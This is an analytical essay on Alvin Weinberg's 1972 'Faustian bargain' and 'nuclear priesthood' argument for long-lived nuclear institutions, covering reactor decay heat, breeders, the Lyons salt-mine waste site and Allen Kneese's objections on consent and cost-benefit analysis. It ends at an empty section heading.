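# Alvin Weinberg's nuclear priesthood: the 1972 argument, its critics and its use in debates about AI

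## Nuclear power and its managers before 1972

Alvin Weinberg (1915–2006) was an American physicist who helped to design the first large nuclear reactors and then directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre in Tennessee, for eighteen years. In a 1971 lecture, which *Science* published in July 1972, he argued that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society, offering abundant energy in return for vigilance and unusually long-lived social institutions. He compared the people needed for this to the "military priesthood" that guards nuclear weapons. Friends and critics adapted the phrase to "nuclear priesthood", meaning a lasting body of specialists in charge of civilian nuclear power.

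In general form, the argument is that some technology is so dangerous that only a trained and permanent group can keep it safe, so such a group is necessary. Economists, lawyers and environmentalists disputed this in the 1970s, and Weinberg kept revising it until the 1990s. A similar argument has since appeared in the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, where some developers hold that dangerous systems are safest in their hands. Judging Weinberg's argument requires a little reactor physics.

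### Heat after shutdown

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms. Each split, called a fission, releases heat, which boils water to drive a turbine, and neutrons, which split more atoms and sustain the chain reaction. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb neutrons, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay, at a rate operators cannot control.

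In *Nuclear Energy*, a 1979 magazine article, Weinberg described a typical large reactor, one that produces 1 million kilowatts of electricity. Its core holds 15 billion curies. One curie is the radioactivity of a gram of radium, and before the first reactor, a gram of radium cost $50,000 and laboratories worked with thousandths or millionths of a curie. Fifteen billion curies is roughly the natural radioactivity associated with all the uranium dissolved in the oceans. While the reactor runs, this radioactivity supplies about 200,000 kilowatts of heat. A week after shutdown it still supplies about 8,500 kilowatts, depending on how long the reactor had been running. Without continued cooling, the fuel melts and releases radioactivity, which may escape from the plant.

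Unlike a coal plant whose fire is out, a reactor that has been shut down still needs coolant, usually pumps and power to move it, and someone to notice when one of these fails. Much of the case for permanent guardians starts from this difference.

During the war, designers relied mainly on distance for protection, putting the big reactors in the desert at Hanford, Washington State, and a smaller pilot reactor in the hills at Oak Ridge. Commercial plants had to be nearer their customers, so engineers relied instead on three barriers: a metal sheath around the fuel pellets, a thick steel pressure vessel with its pipes, and a steel dome encased in concrete. Weinberg wrote that little radioactivity reaches the public if any one of these holds. But a molten core can threaten all three in turn, so designers added an emergency core cooling system, which floods the core with water if the normal supply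 fails.

Two early accidents showed the purpose of the containment dome. In 1957 a British reactor at Windscale, built to make plutonium and without containment, caught fire and released some 20,000 curies of radioactive iodine. In 1961 a small experimental reactor in Idaho ran out of control after someone withdrew a control rod. Three operators died, and some radioactivity escaped because that reactor also had no containment.

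### Plutonium and the breeder

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which tends to absorb a neutron instead and turn into plutonium-239. Every ordinary uranium reactor therefore makes plutonium. Plutonium can also sustain a chain reaction, and it was the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb. Half of any amount of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years.

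After a few years in the core, the fuel is spent and contains leftover uranium, plutonium and intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. An operator can store it whole, or a chemical plant can reprocess it by dissolving it and separating out the plutonium. Reprocessing leaves a highly radioactive liquid, which the American weapons programme had been storing in underground tanks since the war.

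A breeder reactor makes more fissile fuel than it uses. When a fast neutron splits a plutonium atom, the atom releases nearly three new neutrons. One of them has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. If, after losses, uranium-238 absorbs more than one of the others, the reactor makes more plutonium than it burns. A breeder can therefore use the 99 percent of uranium that ordinary reactors mostly waste, which makes even very poor ores worth mining. Weinberg called this "burning the rocks". His promise of abundant energy rested on breeders because ordinary reactors would sooner or later run short of cheap uranium.

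Breeder reactors increase the risk that plutonium will be stolen. When nobody reprocesses spent fuel, the plutonium stays in material too radioactive for a thief to handle. A breeder economy has to repeatedly extract the plutonium, purify it, make it into new fuel and send it back to a reactor, and each breeder produces a surplus that can be used to start others. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb. Weinberg ranked this danger below that of a release from the reactor core, but a breeder economy would still need guards for shipments between plants as well as for the plants.

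Oak Ridge had its own breeder design, in which the fuel was dissolved in a liquid. Spiewak, an engineer who had worked on it, pointed out in his *Preface* to a journal issue in Weinberg's honour that such a reactor would avoid the need to remake solid fuel elements. The government chose a rival type cooled by liquid metal and dropped the Oak Ridge work.

### Weinberg and the technological fix

Weinberg took a doctorate in mathematical biophysics at the University of Chicago in 1939 and then worked under the physicist Eugene Wigner at the university's Metallurgical Laboratory, the wartime cover name for the group that designed reactors to make plutonium. In a note in September 1944 he suggested that water under pressure might cool a power reactor and slow its neutrons. The U.S. Navy's submarine reactors and most of the world's nuclear power stations descend from that idea. He moved to the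 laboratory at Oak Ridge in 1945 and became its research director in 1948 and its director in 1955. According to Roberto and Nestor's *Alvin M. Weinberg* (2014), the laboratory grew from about 1,500 employees at the end of the war to more than 5,000 in 1967, and it designed, built and ran a dozen reactors while he was director.

Outside physics, Weinberg was best known for the phrase "technological fix". Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces it to August 1965, when Weinberg wrote to one of President Johnson's science advisers two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. He had noticed that riots seemed to happen in hot weather, and he proposed air-conditioning the slums. He admitted that this might sound cynical or frivolous, but he thought it would at least allow time for deeper changes.

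Weinberg (1966) set out the idea more fully in a lecture the next year, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* He argued that solving a social problem usually means persuading a great many people to change their behaviour and keep to the change, whereas a technological fix needs far fewer decisions and takes people as they are. His favourite example was the intrauterine device, which a woman decides on once, while the pill requires a decision every day. Another was the hydrogen bomb, which he said had made peace attractive to people who were no better than their grandfathers. He expected cheap nuclear energy to make several other fixes possible, including fresh water from the sea and electric cars that would clear the smog. He acknowledged that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology would never replace social engineering, though it could make social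 engineering "less futile".

A reactor does not fit the idea of a technological fix well. Such a fix is attractive because nobody has to behave any better than before, but with a reactor some people have to behave very well to manage the decay heat for as long as the plant stands. Weinberg was saying this himself by 1971. That is one reason to take the argument seriously, since one would hardly have expected him to dwell on what a machine requires of society.

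Weinberg also had a stake in reactor development. In 1955 almost two-thirds of his laboratory's $32.7 million budget came from the government's reactor development division, and by his own account he was "preoccupied with the laboratory's survival". But his worries about safety set him at odds with the agency that paid him and with Chet Holifield, the congressman who chaired the committee that oversaw it. Late in 1972 he learned that he would lose the directorship. Roberto and Nestor describe the quarrel and then the dismissal, but don't say whether one caused the other.

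### Who ran the reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly. A new five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), owned everything from bombs to research reactors. Weinberg later reflected that if this arrangement had lasted, the country's power reactors might all have ended up at perhaps 25 remote sites, surrounded by villages whose people were used to handling radioactivity. He added that this could never have happened, because the private utilities feared a nuclear version of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company created under the New Deal.

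The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under licence. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, written for the agency that now regulates American reactors, found that few people at the time thought the country needed atomic power soon, but many feared that the Soviet Union or even Britain would develop it first. The Act also made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these jobs were incompatible within one agency, and that the AEC gradually lost public trust in its work on safety because it put the other two first.

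The AEC's commissioners openly favoured nuclear power. One of them, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that it would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commissioners also knew that one bad accident could set the industry back for years, but the licensing procedure still favoured construction. A company could get a construction permit on "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and settle the open questions while building it. When the chairman of the AEC's panel of outside safety experts explained the standard to Congress in 1956, he said that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". The public's safety therefore depended on the judgment of a small group of specialists, most of whom wanted the technology to succeed.

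That same year a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie. The AEC granted the permit despite the safety panel's reservations, which led to a bitter fight between the AEC and its overseers in Congress. Ten years later, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in that reactor and part of the core melted. The primary system and the containment both held, so both sides could cite the accident in their favor.

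Utilities were slow to take up nuclear power. Costs were high, profits were far off, and executives said openly that accidents were possible. A bill to have the government build six pilot plants failed narrowly in Congress, and the AEC continued to rely on subsidy and persuasion. Orders then surged in the late 1960s, and by 1979, 41 utilities had about 70 large reactors. When Weinberg wrote, civilian nuclear power was not run by anything like a nuclear priesthood. The people who knew most about radioactivity mostly worked in government laboratories, while the reactors were run by utilities whose experience was with coal and oil.

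### The cooling test and the salt mine

As reactors grew, experts lost confidence that the containment dome could hold a fully melted core. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system to keep the core from melting. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tried emergency cooling on a small model that used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. They let the cooling water escape through a simulated pipe break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and most of it ran out through the break without reaching the heaters.

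The model was tiny next to a power reactor, so its failure did not prove that the real systems would fail. But nobody had tested the real systems at full scale, and the case for them rested on calculation. The AEC issued interim rules and, in January 1972, opened a public hearing, where the independent Union of Concerned Scientists and dissenting engineers from within the nuclear programme challenged its assurances. The hearing lasted until July 1973. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) summarised an expert review that found no reason to doubt that the systems would work in most circumstances, but also found the data too poor to quantify that judgement.

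Weinberg had mixed views on public debate about reactor accidents. The Scientist quotes him, from his time as director, complaining that each unlikely accident becomes plausible once people discuss it in public, until reactors are "loaded down with safety system after safety system". He then made a point of praising the American habit of arguing such things in the open.

The second problem was waste, which involved Oak Ridge directly. In 1957 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had recommended burying high-level waste in salt, which is dry and tends to close its own cracks. Scientists from Weinberg's laboratory tested the idea in an abandoned salt mine under the town of Lyons, Kansas. Walker's *An “Atomic Garbage Dump” for Kansas* (2006) describes how, between 1965 and 1968, they lowered canisters of fuel into holes in the mine floor, about a thousand feet down, and measured the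 effects of heat and radiation on the salt. They reported that "most of the major technical problems" were solved.

The AEC needed a disposal site quickly because it had promised an Idaho senator in June 1970 that it would move waste out of his state. William Hambleton, the director of the Kansas Geological Survey, had already warned Governor Robert Docking that the tests showed how salt behaves in general but revealed too little about this site, which would need careful drilling. In March 1971 Docking asked Congress to withhold the money until further tests were done. Otherwise, he wrote in a letter excerpted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *40 years ago* (2011), Kansans would be unable to stop the project if problems came up.

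Oil drillers had left hundreds of undocumented holes in the area, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas nearly was waste site*, and water could have seeped down through them and carried radioactivity out. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had said in its environmental statement on Lyons that the waste needed isolation for thousands of years. The laboratory's work on salt was sound within its scope, but state geologists from outside the AEC were the ones who pressed the question of the holes.

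The AEC dropped the Lyons site in 1972. By March it had picked three other sites in the state for study (Kansas Geological Survey, 1972). When Weinberg's article appeared in *Science* that July, the cooling hearing was still unfinished and there was no permanent site for the waste.

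## Weinberg's argument of 1971–72

Weinberg gave his lecture in Philadelphia in 1971, at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, to mark the centenary of the birth of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. *Science* published it on 7 July 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy". He discussed reactor safety and waste disposal first, then the bargain, the comparison with nuclear weapons and his verdict.

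Robert West, a chemist at the University of Wisconsin, reprinted the central passage of Weinberg's article, with some cuts, in a 1975 essay in the *Wisconsin Academy Review*. Weinberg gave the technical steps of the argument in a speech to science writers in Boulder, Colorado, in November 1972, when he had just lost the directorship at Oak Ridge. *Weinberg on Nuclear Safety* (2016), a post on the pro-nuclear blog Nuclear Green, quotes the speech at length. In the speech he went through the same hazards as in the article and closed with the same bargain in nearly the same words, so for safety and waste it can be used in place of the article.

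### Reactor safety

Weinberg began the speech by saying that nuclear power had done less damage to health and the environment per kilowatt-hour than coal or oil. He cited Lester Lave, a professor at Carnegie-Mellon University, who estimated that the damage from mining alone was twelve times higher for coal. Lave based this on the roughly 120,000 coal miners who were drawing about $300 a month in compensation for black lung. Weinberg also cited a calculation that Los Angeles County could have 160,000 large nuclear plants before their routine emissions exceeded official air standards, but only 23 plants burning natural gas or 10 burning oil.

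As Weinberg said, these figures cover plants that work as intended. He thought the whole safety question was about cases where a plant, or something that serves it, goes badly wrong. The industry had done well so far, but he asked whether that would continue once large reactors "dot the landscape everywhere".

Weinberg used a forecast of a million megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or a thousand large reactors. If, for illustration, each reactor had a serious accident once in ten thousand years of operation on average, ten reactors would have one every thousand years and a thousand reactors would have one every ten years. Operators of a large fleet therefore need a much lower accident rate per reactor than operators of a small one to keep the public equally safe.

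Weinberg said of routine emissions from nuclear plants that "a technological fix has completely resolved a controversy". The standards limited the dose at a plant's boundary to 5 percent of what people receive from natural sources, and plants were meeting them. For comparison, he noted that sleeping next to one's wife gives a dose of about 7 percent of that limit, from the radioactive potassium in her body.

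He had no such fix for the worst accident. For a small reactor, engineers could prove by calculation that the containment would hold even if the core lost all cooling. For a large one, they could not rule out that a molten core would burn its way into the ground, which they called the China Syndrome, though nobody had shown that it would. Designers had originally added the backup cooling systems to spare the owner a ruined plant and an awkward clean-up. Weinberg said that people now had to regard them as the public's ultimate protection.

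This change explains much of the rest of his argument, because by building bigger reactors the industry had moved from relying on a structure to relying more heavily on people. A containment shell protects mainly by being in place, but an emergency cooling system has to start on demand after standing idle for years, so someone must test the pumps, check the valves and notice when a fault develops.

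### Transport and wastes

A breeder economy also has to transport its fuel. In the speech, Weinberg assumed that fast breeders would supply two-thirds of the million megawatts. Reactors would send out 7,000 to 12,000 shipments of spent fuel a year, with 60 to 100 loaded casks in transit at any time. A cask might hold 1.5 tons of fuel only thirty days out of the core, which would carry 75 million curies and give off 300 kilowatts of heat. A cask from an ordinary reactor of the time might carry 7 million curies and give off 30 kilowatts. If every breeder cask held fuel only thirty days out of the core, 4.5 to 7.5 billion curies would be in transit, or up to half of what a large reactor has in its core.

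Weinberg proposed building the chemical plants next to the reactors, in what he called nuclear parks, so that the transport hazard would "largely disappear". He also thought that reprocessing plants could release practically nothing, at an extra cost of about a twentieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Both remedies are partly technological fixes, but a park concentrates reactors, chemical plants and plutonium in one place and needs able people for as long as it runs.

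According to Weinberg, wastes containing plutonium stay dangerous for 200,000 years. That is a little over eight of plutonium's half-lives (the 24,000 years in which half of it decays), after which about a third of one percent is left. Much of the radioactivity in younger waste comes from fragments of split atoms such as strontium-90 and caesium-137, which have half-lives of around thirty years. After three hundred years, or ten half-lives, about a thousandth of these is left. How long the waste must be guarded therefore depends heavily on how much plutonium it contains. Some universities and churches have lasted three hundred years, but no human institution has lasted anywhere near 200,000.

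In 1972 Weinberg gave two different accounts of what the wastes require. In the *Science* article he thought that waste in a salt mine might need only a little watching, mostly to stop people in the future from drilling into it. (Undocumented drill holes had just helped to end his laboratory's own salt-mine project at Lyons.) He was much more severe in November, when he reviewed a book on the social consequences of nuclear energy for *Nature*. *Future problem*, an article by the science columnist Bernard Dixon in *The Spectator*, quotes the review. Weinberg wanted an assurance that "from now to perpetuity our social institutions retain sufficient stability" to guarantee a "cadre" who would look after the wastes, and he called this "one of the heaviest social consequences of nuclear technology".

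These two accounts do not fit together well. A land office could provide light supervision against drillers, whereas a guaranteed cadre is a standing body of trained people. The AEC had given up Lyons in the meantime, which may have made Weinberg more pessimistic about burial, but the lines Dixon quotes do not confirm this.

### The bargain

"We nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society," Weinberg wrote. In the legend, Faust gives the devil his soul in exchange for knowledge and power. Taken literally, the image makes society Faust and the nuclear engineers the devil, which is a strange role for Weinberg to give his own profession. He also described the bargain as already made.

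In the deal Weinberg described, the engineers offered energy from the breeder, which he called a "catalytic nuclear burner". The plutonium acts rather like a catalyst, since the breeder replaces what it burns. He called this source of energy "inexhaustible" in the article, but Nuclear Green shows that he called it "almost inexhaustible" in the November speech. He also said in the speech that even ordinary reactors offered cheaper energy than fossil fuel, and that nuclear power was almost free of pollution "when properly handled".

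Society's side of the bargain was "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions", of a kind people were not used to. This obligation is continuous, because society gets clean energy only as long as somebody handles the plants properly. Unlike a buyer who stops paying and loses the goods, a society that stopped keeping its side of the bargain would still have the reactors and the waste, with nobody fit to look after them.

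Weinberg demanded both vigilance and longevity, and he was less sure about the second. Vigilance required the best techniques and people of high expertise and purpose, which he thought society could manage fairly easily. Longevity meant that institutions should last, and in the article he said he hoped this might turn out to be unnecessary. He reasoned that permanent nuclear parks would always have competent people on the spot to deal with the wastes.

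That hope soon dropped out of other people's summaries. In *The Faustian Bargain* (1973), the economist Allen Kneese described the demand as great vigilance and the highest quality control, "continuously and indefinitely". Weinberg's own later versions are firm too. In 1979 he said that nuclear energy required "an unprecedented degree of expertise, attention to detail, and social stability". In *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese version of a sequel he had written the year before, Weinberg (1996) quoted the original passage and asked whether each party had kept its side of the bargain. His translator turned "longevity" into something closer to "eternal continuance". The claim in these later versions is more absolute than the one Weinberg made in 1972.

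### The military priesthood

Weinberg then cited nuclear weapons as a case where society had already met such a demand. "In a sense," he wrote, "we have established a military priesthood." Its members guard against the inadvertent use of the weapons. They have to stay ready for war while preventing the human errors that could start one, a balance that seems precarious "a priori". Weinberg wrote that the bomb had "called forth" this priesthood, that it would not go away, "at least not soon", and that in a way everyone depended on it for survival. He added that peaceful nuclear energy "probably will make demands of the same sort on our society", possibly for longer.

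Weinberg uses "a priori" to say that someone reasoning in advance would have expected the arrangement to fail, yet it had held. He can then suggest that another demanding arrangement, for reactors, might hold as well. The evidence was thin, because an arrangement with a small yearly chance of failure could easily go 27 years without an accidental nuclear war. But the comparison did at least show that a modern society could watch a machine very closely for a generation.

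Differences between the two jobs also limit what the comparison can prove. The armed forces that guard weapons belong to a single state, which pays for them whether or not they make money. In the United States of 1972, dozens of private utilities were buying reactors, and each had to consider its shareholders and the cost of power. Civilian nuclear power had not "called forth" anything like a priesthood by then, although the AEC had licensed commercial plants for well over a decade. If the hazard produced its own guardians automatically, some sign of them should have been visible. Weinberg seems to have eventually accepted this, because by 1979 he was campaigning for a professional "nuclear cadre".

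In the 1972 passage, Weinberg drew a comparison with a priesthood and used it to predict that nuclear energy would make similar demands on society. He hedged with "in a sense", "it seems to me", "probably" and "possibly". He did not propose founding an order of nuclear priests, but he did recommend using nuclear energy, and he thought this would require people to do the work he had compared to a priesthood's. His critics could therefore fairly treat the priesthood as a consequence of his position, but not as an ideal he had put forward.

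In the passage that West reprinted, Weinberg does not say how members of the military priesthood, or their civilian counterparts, are chosen, or who supervises or dismisses them. He does not call them an elite or suggest that they select themselves. His remark about people of high expertise and purpose sets a standard for the staff but does not specify who would apply it. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Alvin Weinberg* credits him with coining "nuclear priesthood", but in this passage the priesthood is military. The glosses are understandable, though, because Weinberg himself chose the word "priesthood", and most people think of priests as ordaining other priests and knowing things that the congregation does not.

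### Farming as a precedent

The article's other historical comparison came from Eugene Wigner, Weinberg's wartime chief. Wigner suggested that people took on a permanent commitment when they gave up hunting and gathering for agriculture. They had to work the land every year and preserve the knowledge of how to do it, because hunting alone could no longer feed the larger population. Weinberg thought that nuclear power committed people in a similar way, for as long as they had no other energy source as large.

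This comparison is better than the weapons one in one respect, since farming has lasted for some ten thousand years and outlived many governments. This suggests that a skill can outlive any particular institution when very many people practise it and need it daily. But few people operate reactors. A bad harvest is also a local disaster, and farmers can plant again the next year, while a lapse in guarding plutonium might not be recoverable.

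By 1973 people were also making other comparisons, including to the Pyramids and the Dutch dikes. Kneese, who did not say who had made them, thought neither apt and offered the irrigation works of ancient Persia instead. He wrote that a civilisation ended when Tamerlane destroyed those works in the fourteenth century. Wigner's example was also agriculture, but Kneese's shows it failing once nobody can maintain it.

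### The verdict

Weinberg ended by asking whether mankind was prepared to be vigilant for ever. He admitted this was a serious thing to ask, but judged that nearly limitless, fairly cheap and clean energy was well worth it.

Weinberg made the benefit of nuclear power look large partly by comparing it with coal. The comparison is fair for normal operation, where the black lung figures are hard to dispute. It is much less informative about accidents, and it leaves out the two-hundred-thousand-year commitment, for which he weighed no counterpart from coal in the speech. His verdict also depends on nothing better being available in the long run. A society with another abundant source of energy could decline the bargain and lose little.

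The argument also depends on the breeder reactor and its cost. In the sequel, Weinberg recalculated that cost. In 1972 an ordinary reactor cost about $400 per kilowatt of capacity, and he and his colleagues expected a breeder to cost about $500. Uranium would have had to rise to roughly $75 a kilogram before the breeder's fuel savings covered the extra $100. By 1991 the cost of ordinary reactors had risen about fivefold, and he estimated that a breeder would cost around $500 more per kilowatt. A breeder would then be economical only if uranium rose above $500 a kilogram, and it was selling for about $15.

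The physics of the breeder had worked: the French Phénix reactor made 1.13 new atoms of plutonium for each one it burned. But Weinberg conceded that the dream of breeder power had faded because the machines cost too much to build. By the early 1990s the world had 426 ordinary reactors, which supplied about 6 percent of its primary energy. That benefit is substantial but much smaller than the one he had used in 1972 to justify the lasting vigilance nuclear power requires, and the plutonium in the waste lasts just as long as it would have with breeders.

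Weinberg coined the term "trans-science" for questions that people can put in scientific language but that science cannot answer. Kneese pointed out that whether the benefits of fission justify its hazards is such a question. So by Weinberg's own standard, knowing far more than his readers about decay heat did not make him a better judge of whether fission was worth its hazards, or of what their descendants should have to do.

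### The argument in steps

The case comes down to five claims and a conclusion:

1. Fission creates hazards that last a very long time.
2. No device or design removes them.
3. Skilled and vigilant people can contain them.
4. So a society that uses fission must maintain institutions able to supply such people for as long as the hazards last.
5. The energy is worth this price.

Therefore society should accept the bargain.

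The claim that the hazards last is the firmest of these, since it rests on measured half-lives, but it combines two different hazards. A running reactor core is extremely dangerous and needs constant expert attention, but the danger falls within years of a final shutdown. Buried waste may stay dangerous for 200,000 years, but it needs very little attention if it is buried well. The picture of highly skilled people on duty forever combines the skill needed to run a reactor with the lifetime of the waste. Such people would be needed forever only if reactors kept running forever, which is what "inexhaustible" energy means. A society that used fission for fifty years and then stopped would need experts for some decades and light supervision after that, provided it had found somewhere to put the waste.

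The claim that no device removes the hazard depends on the reactor's design. It was true of the big reactors of 1972 but, by Weinberg's own account, had not been true of small ones, because their containment could hold even an uncooled core. Nuclear Green, whose author's father worked on reactor safety at Oak Ridge, argues that Weinberg's laboratory already had a way out of the bargain. The laboratory's molten-salt reactor might have burned plutonium and similar elements as fuel, leaving waste that stopped being dangerous after about 300 years. The post concedes that nobody had worked this out by 1972, and the Oak Ridge engineers it quotes from two decades later still said the idea needed further work. Even if it succeeded, the waste would have to be guarded for 300 years instead of 200,000, and the plants would still have to be run. That would be an enormous improvement, but institutions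 would still face demands well beyond any that the owner of a coal plant has to meet.

Weinberg's evidence that skilled people could contain the hazard was the record since 1942. He recalled that one of his first wartime jobs was to estimate the danger from radioactive carbon in the early air-cooled reactors, and that General Groves, who ran the bomb project, had insisted on moving Enrico Fermi's first reactor out of the middle of Chicago. The habit of caution was real, but it had developed mostly in government laboratories with a few small reactors, and the fires and meltdowns of the period had happened to reactors run by specialists. When Weinberg asked about a landscape full of reactors, he was admitting that thirty good years did not settle whether skilled people could contain the hazard.

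The conclusion that society needs institutions that last as long as the hazard depends on two earlier claims, that skilled people can contain the danger and that no device can. If a device could contain it, society would not need the people. If an institution has a fixed chance of collapsing in any century, that chance must be about one in three thousand for the institution to have even odds of lasting 2,000 centuries without a break. No historian could certify such a figure for any institution. Weinberg's hope that longevity would prove unnecessary therefore looks sensible, and much of the argument depends on it. If a lapse of a century or two would do little harm, the demand is one that societies have met before. If any lapse would be catastrophic, the arithmetic suggests that society probably cannot meet the demand, in which case it should refuse the bargain.

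### Function, profession and incumbents

"Institutions" can mean the function of guarding, the profession trained to do it, or the incumbents, who are the particular people or firms that hold the job now. It matters which of these has to be permanent. Cities have always needed protection from fire, but the work has passed from neighbours with buckets to volunteer companies and then to paid municipal brigades. The function lasted throughout, while the fire-fighting profession is fairly recent. A volunteer company could not have argued that it had to be permanent because the danger of fire was.

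Weinberg's premises support a permanent function well. If the waste is dangerous for 200,000 years and no device makes it safe, somebody has to tend it, or at least monitor it, for that long. West noted that one could argue that the weapons programme had already burdened the future with this task, and that nuclear power would only add to the burden. If so, part of the function was already permanent by 1972, whatever society decided about reactors.

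The case for a permanent profession also depends on the work requiring long training and regular practice, and on people being unable to relearn it from written records if the occupation died out. This is very plausible for operating reactors and reprocessing plants. In his 1979 article *Can we fix nuclear energy*, Weinberg still named the 15 billion curies inside an operating reactor as the primary issue, and nobody would want beginners in charge of those. It is much less plausible for waste deep in salt, since keeping drillers away takes a map and some legal authority. The premises therefore support a permanent profession provided that society keeps running reactors or keeps its waste in stores that need active care. The second condition was a real possibility in 1972, because the AEC had no permanent site.

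Weinberg's premises do not support keeping the same group in charge permanently. That would require an indispensability claim, that only this group can keep the hazard safe, either because no outsider could learn the work or because handing it over would be more dangerous than leaving it where it is. Weinberg did not make this claim in the passages that West and Nuclear Green quote, and several things he did say count against it. He demanded vigilance from society, a wider group than the people running the plants. In Boulder he described the hearings on emergency cooling as arduous and sometimes acrimonious, but credited them with forcing everybody, including outside objectors, to go through a possible accident in "excruciating detail". He said the resulting rules were more conservative. Some of this vigilance came from people with no job in the industry, as it had in Kansas.

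Weinberg would not have picked the incumbents of 1972, which were mostly utilities used to coal. On this reading, he was asking for better custodians than the existing ones, which makes his argument awkward for an incumbent to use.

A working life is about forty years, so 200,000 years of guarding would take five thousand successive working lives. Nearly all of the guarding would fall to the first guardians' successors, so it would depend on how each generation recruits and trains the next, and on who can remove people who have grown careless. Weinberg left these questions about membership open in 1972.

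## Objections about consent and civil liberties, 1973–75

In 1972 Weinberg wrote as if nuclear engineers and society had already made their bargain. A year later the economist Allen Kneese argued that society had not yet agreed, and that no technical profession had the authority to agree on its behalf. Kneese directed environmental quality research at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. The AEC had invited comments on a document that called for a cost-benefit analysis in the environmental statement for a power reactor. Kneese had long practiced cost-benefit analysis, though he had no special knowledge of nuclear energy, and he replied that the method could not settle the most important questions about fission.

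### What the sums leave out

Cost-benefit analysts put a money value on everyone's gains and losses and recommend a project if the gains are larger. Kneese pointed out that they usually ignore who gains and who loses, which is acceptable only if the redistribution is "inconsequential" for some reason. Fission gives one generation electricity and leaves the waste to much later generations, and he knew of no theory that economists could use to weigh one against the other. He also warned that the benefits of fission, such as electricity, are much easier to put into figures than hazards such as fanatical terrorism, so the benefits may seem more real.

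Discounting, which Kneese did not discuss in his statement, shows how serious the difficulty is. Economists normally count a future loss at less than a present one, because money invested today grows. At 5 percent a year, $1 billion of damage two hundred years from now counts as about $58,000 today, and the same damage twenty thousand years from now counts as practically nothing. Without discounting, a harm of $1 million a year adds up to $200 billion over the 200,000 years for which the waste stays dangerous. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the discount rate, and choosing a rate for people not yet born is an ethical decision.

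Kneese thought the burden of monitoring the waste would be irreversible even if society used fission for only a few decades. The size of that burden depends on where the waste is stored. After the failure at Lyons, the AEC was concentrating on surface stores meant to last about a hundred years, which would need continuous and sophisticated management. His worst case was a nuclear weapon hitting a single surface store that held all the high-level waste accumulated by 2000. He cited a second-hand estimate that the fallout could be about 500 times that from all past nuclear tests. This scenario is at least as strong a reason to bury the waste as it is to avoid making it.

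### Who can consent

Kneese wanted Congress to decide openly and explicitly whether to accept the bargain, after a full national discussion and while the country still depended little on fission. He suggested hearings before a committee with broad responsibilities, such as the Joint Economic Committee, or a specially appointed one. He thought specialised technical committees were unsuitable, presumably including the one that oversaw the AEC.

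A vote in Congress would fix only part of the problem Kneese had described. It would stop experts from deciding for everyone else, but it would not give people living in the year 4000 a say. Nobody can get the consent of later generations to anything, including dams and public debt. If that alone made a project wrong, almost every lasting project would be wrong. His case therefore also depends on the claims that later people could not undo the choice and that they would face "unparalleled disaster" if they stopped looking after its results.

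He used these claims to reject the comparisons with the Pyramids and the Dutch dikes. The ancient Egyptians could have dismantled the Pyramids and cremated the Pharaohs if their religion had changed, and robbers looted most of the tombs in ancient times anyway. This is a good point, because neglecting a pyramid does no serious harm to people.

The Dutch dikes are a harder case for Kneese. They need constant maintenance, and many people live behind them. He noted that the North Sea had breached them in the 1950s and believed that nobody had died, but the flood of 1953 in fact killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch therefore already live with a permanent duty of vigilance, and people die when it fails. Irreversibility is still a difference, because the Dutch could drain the land and rebuild, whereas plutonium that has escaped into the environment stays dangerous for tens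 of thousands of years.

Kneese preferred the comparison with the irrigation works of ancient Persia. It fits the energy supply quite well, because a country that got most of its electricity from breeders would be in serious trouble if it could no longer run them. It fits the waste badly, because the Persians suffered from losing the benefit of their canals, while nuclear waste can harm people long after the benefits have ended. Kneese himself conceded that none of these examples helps much with the time scale. The Athenians built the Parthenon about 2,500 years ago, which is only a little more than a hundredth of 200,000 years.

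### Keeping fission in reserve

Kneese suggested phasing out the existing reactors, spending heavily on cleaning up fossil fuels, and pricing energy at its full social cost, which would limit demand. He estimated that cleaning up coal thoroughly, including restoring mined land, would add about 20 percent to costs for large new plants. A few reactors might keep running to burn up the existing plutonium. Scientists would move to fusion, solar and geothermal energy while continuing some research on breeders. If they found no clean and abundant source, fission would still be available as a "developed technological standby", and using it might then look ethically different.

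This proposal treats later generations better than a vote in Congress does, because it leaves more of the choice to them. They can still adopt fission if it has been held back, but they cannot get rid of waste they have inherited. Keeping fission in reserve would be hard, though, because people maintain the skill of running reactors by practising it, and a research programme would preserve only part of it. Kneese was also relying on hopeful forecasts about fusion. Leaders of the American fusion programme had recently said that a demonstration reactor might be possible by the mid-1990s, but none was built.

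The biggest weakness in Kneese's argument is its reliance on coal as a stopgap. He expected coal's pollution to be shorter-lived and called its hazards "known devils". But carbon dioxide from coal goes on warming the climate for centuries, so coal would also have imposed a lasting burden on people who had not agreed to it. His objection to fission still holds, but irreversibility counts against coal too.

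### Trans-science and the limits of experts

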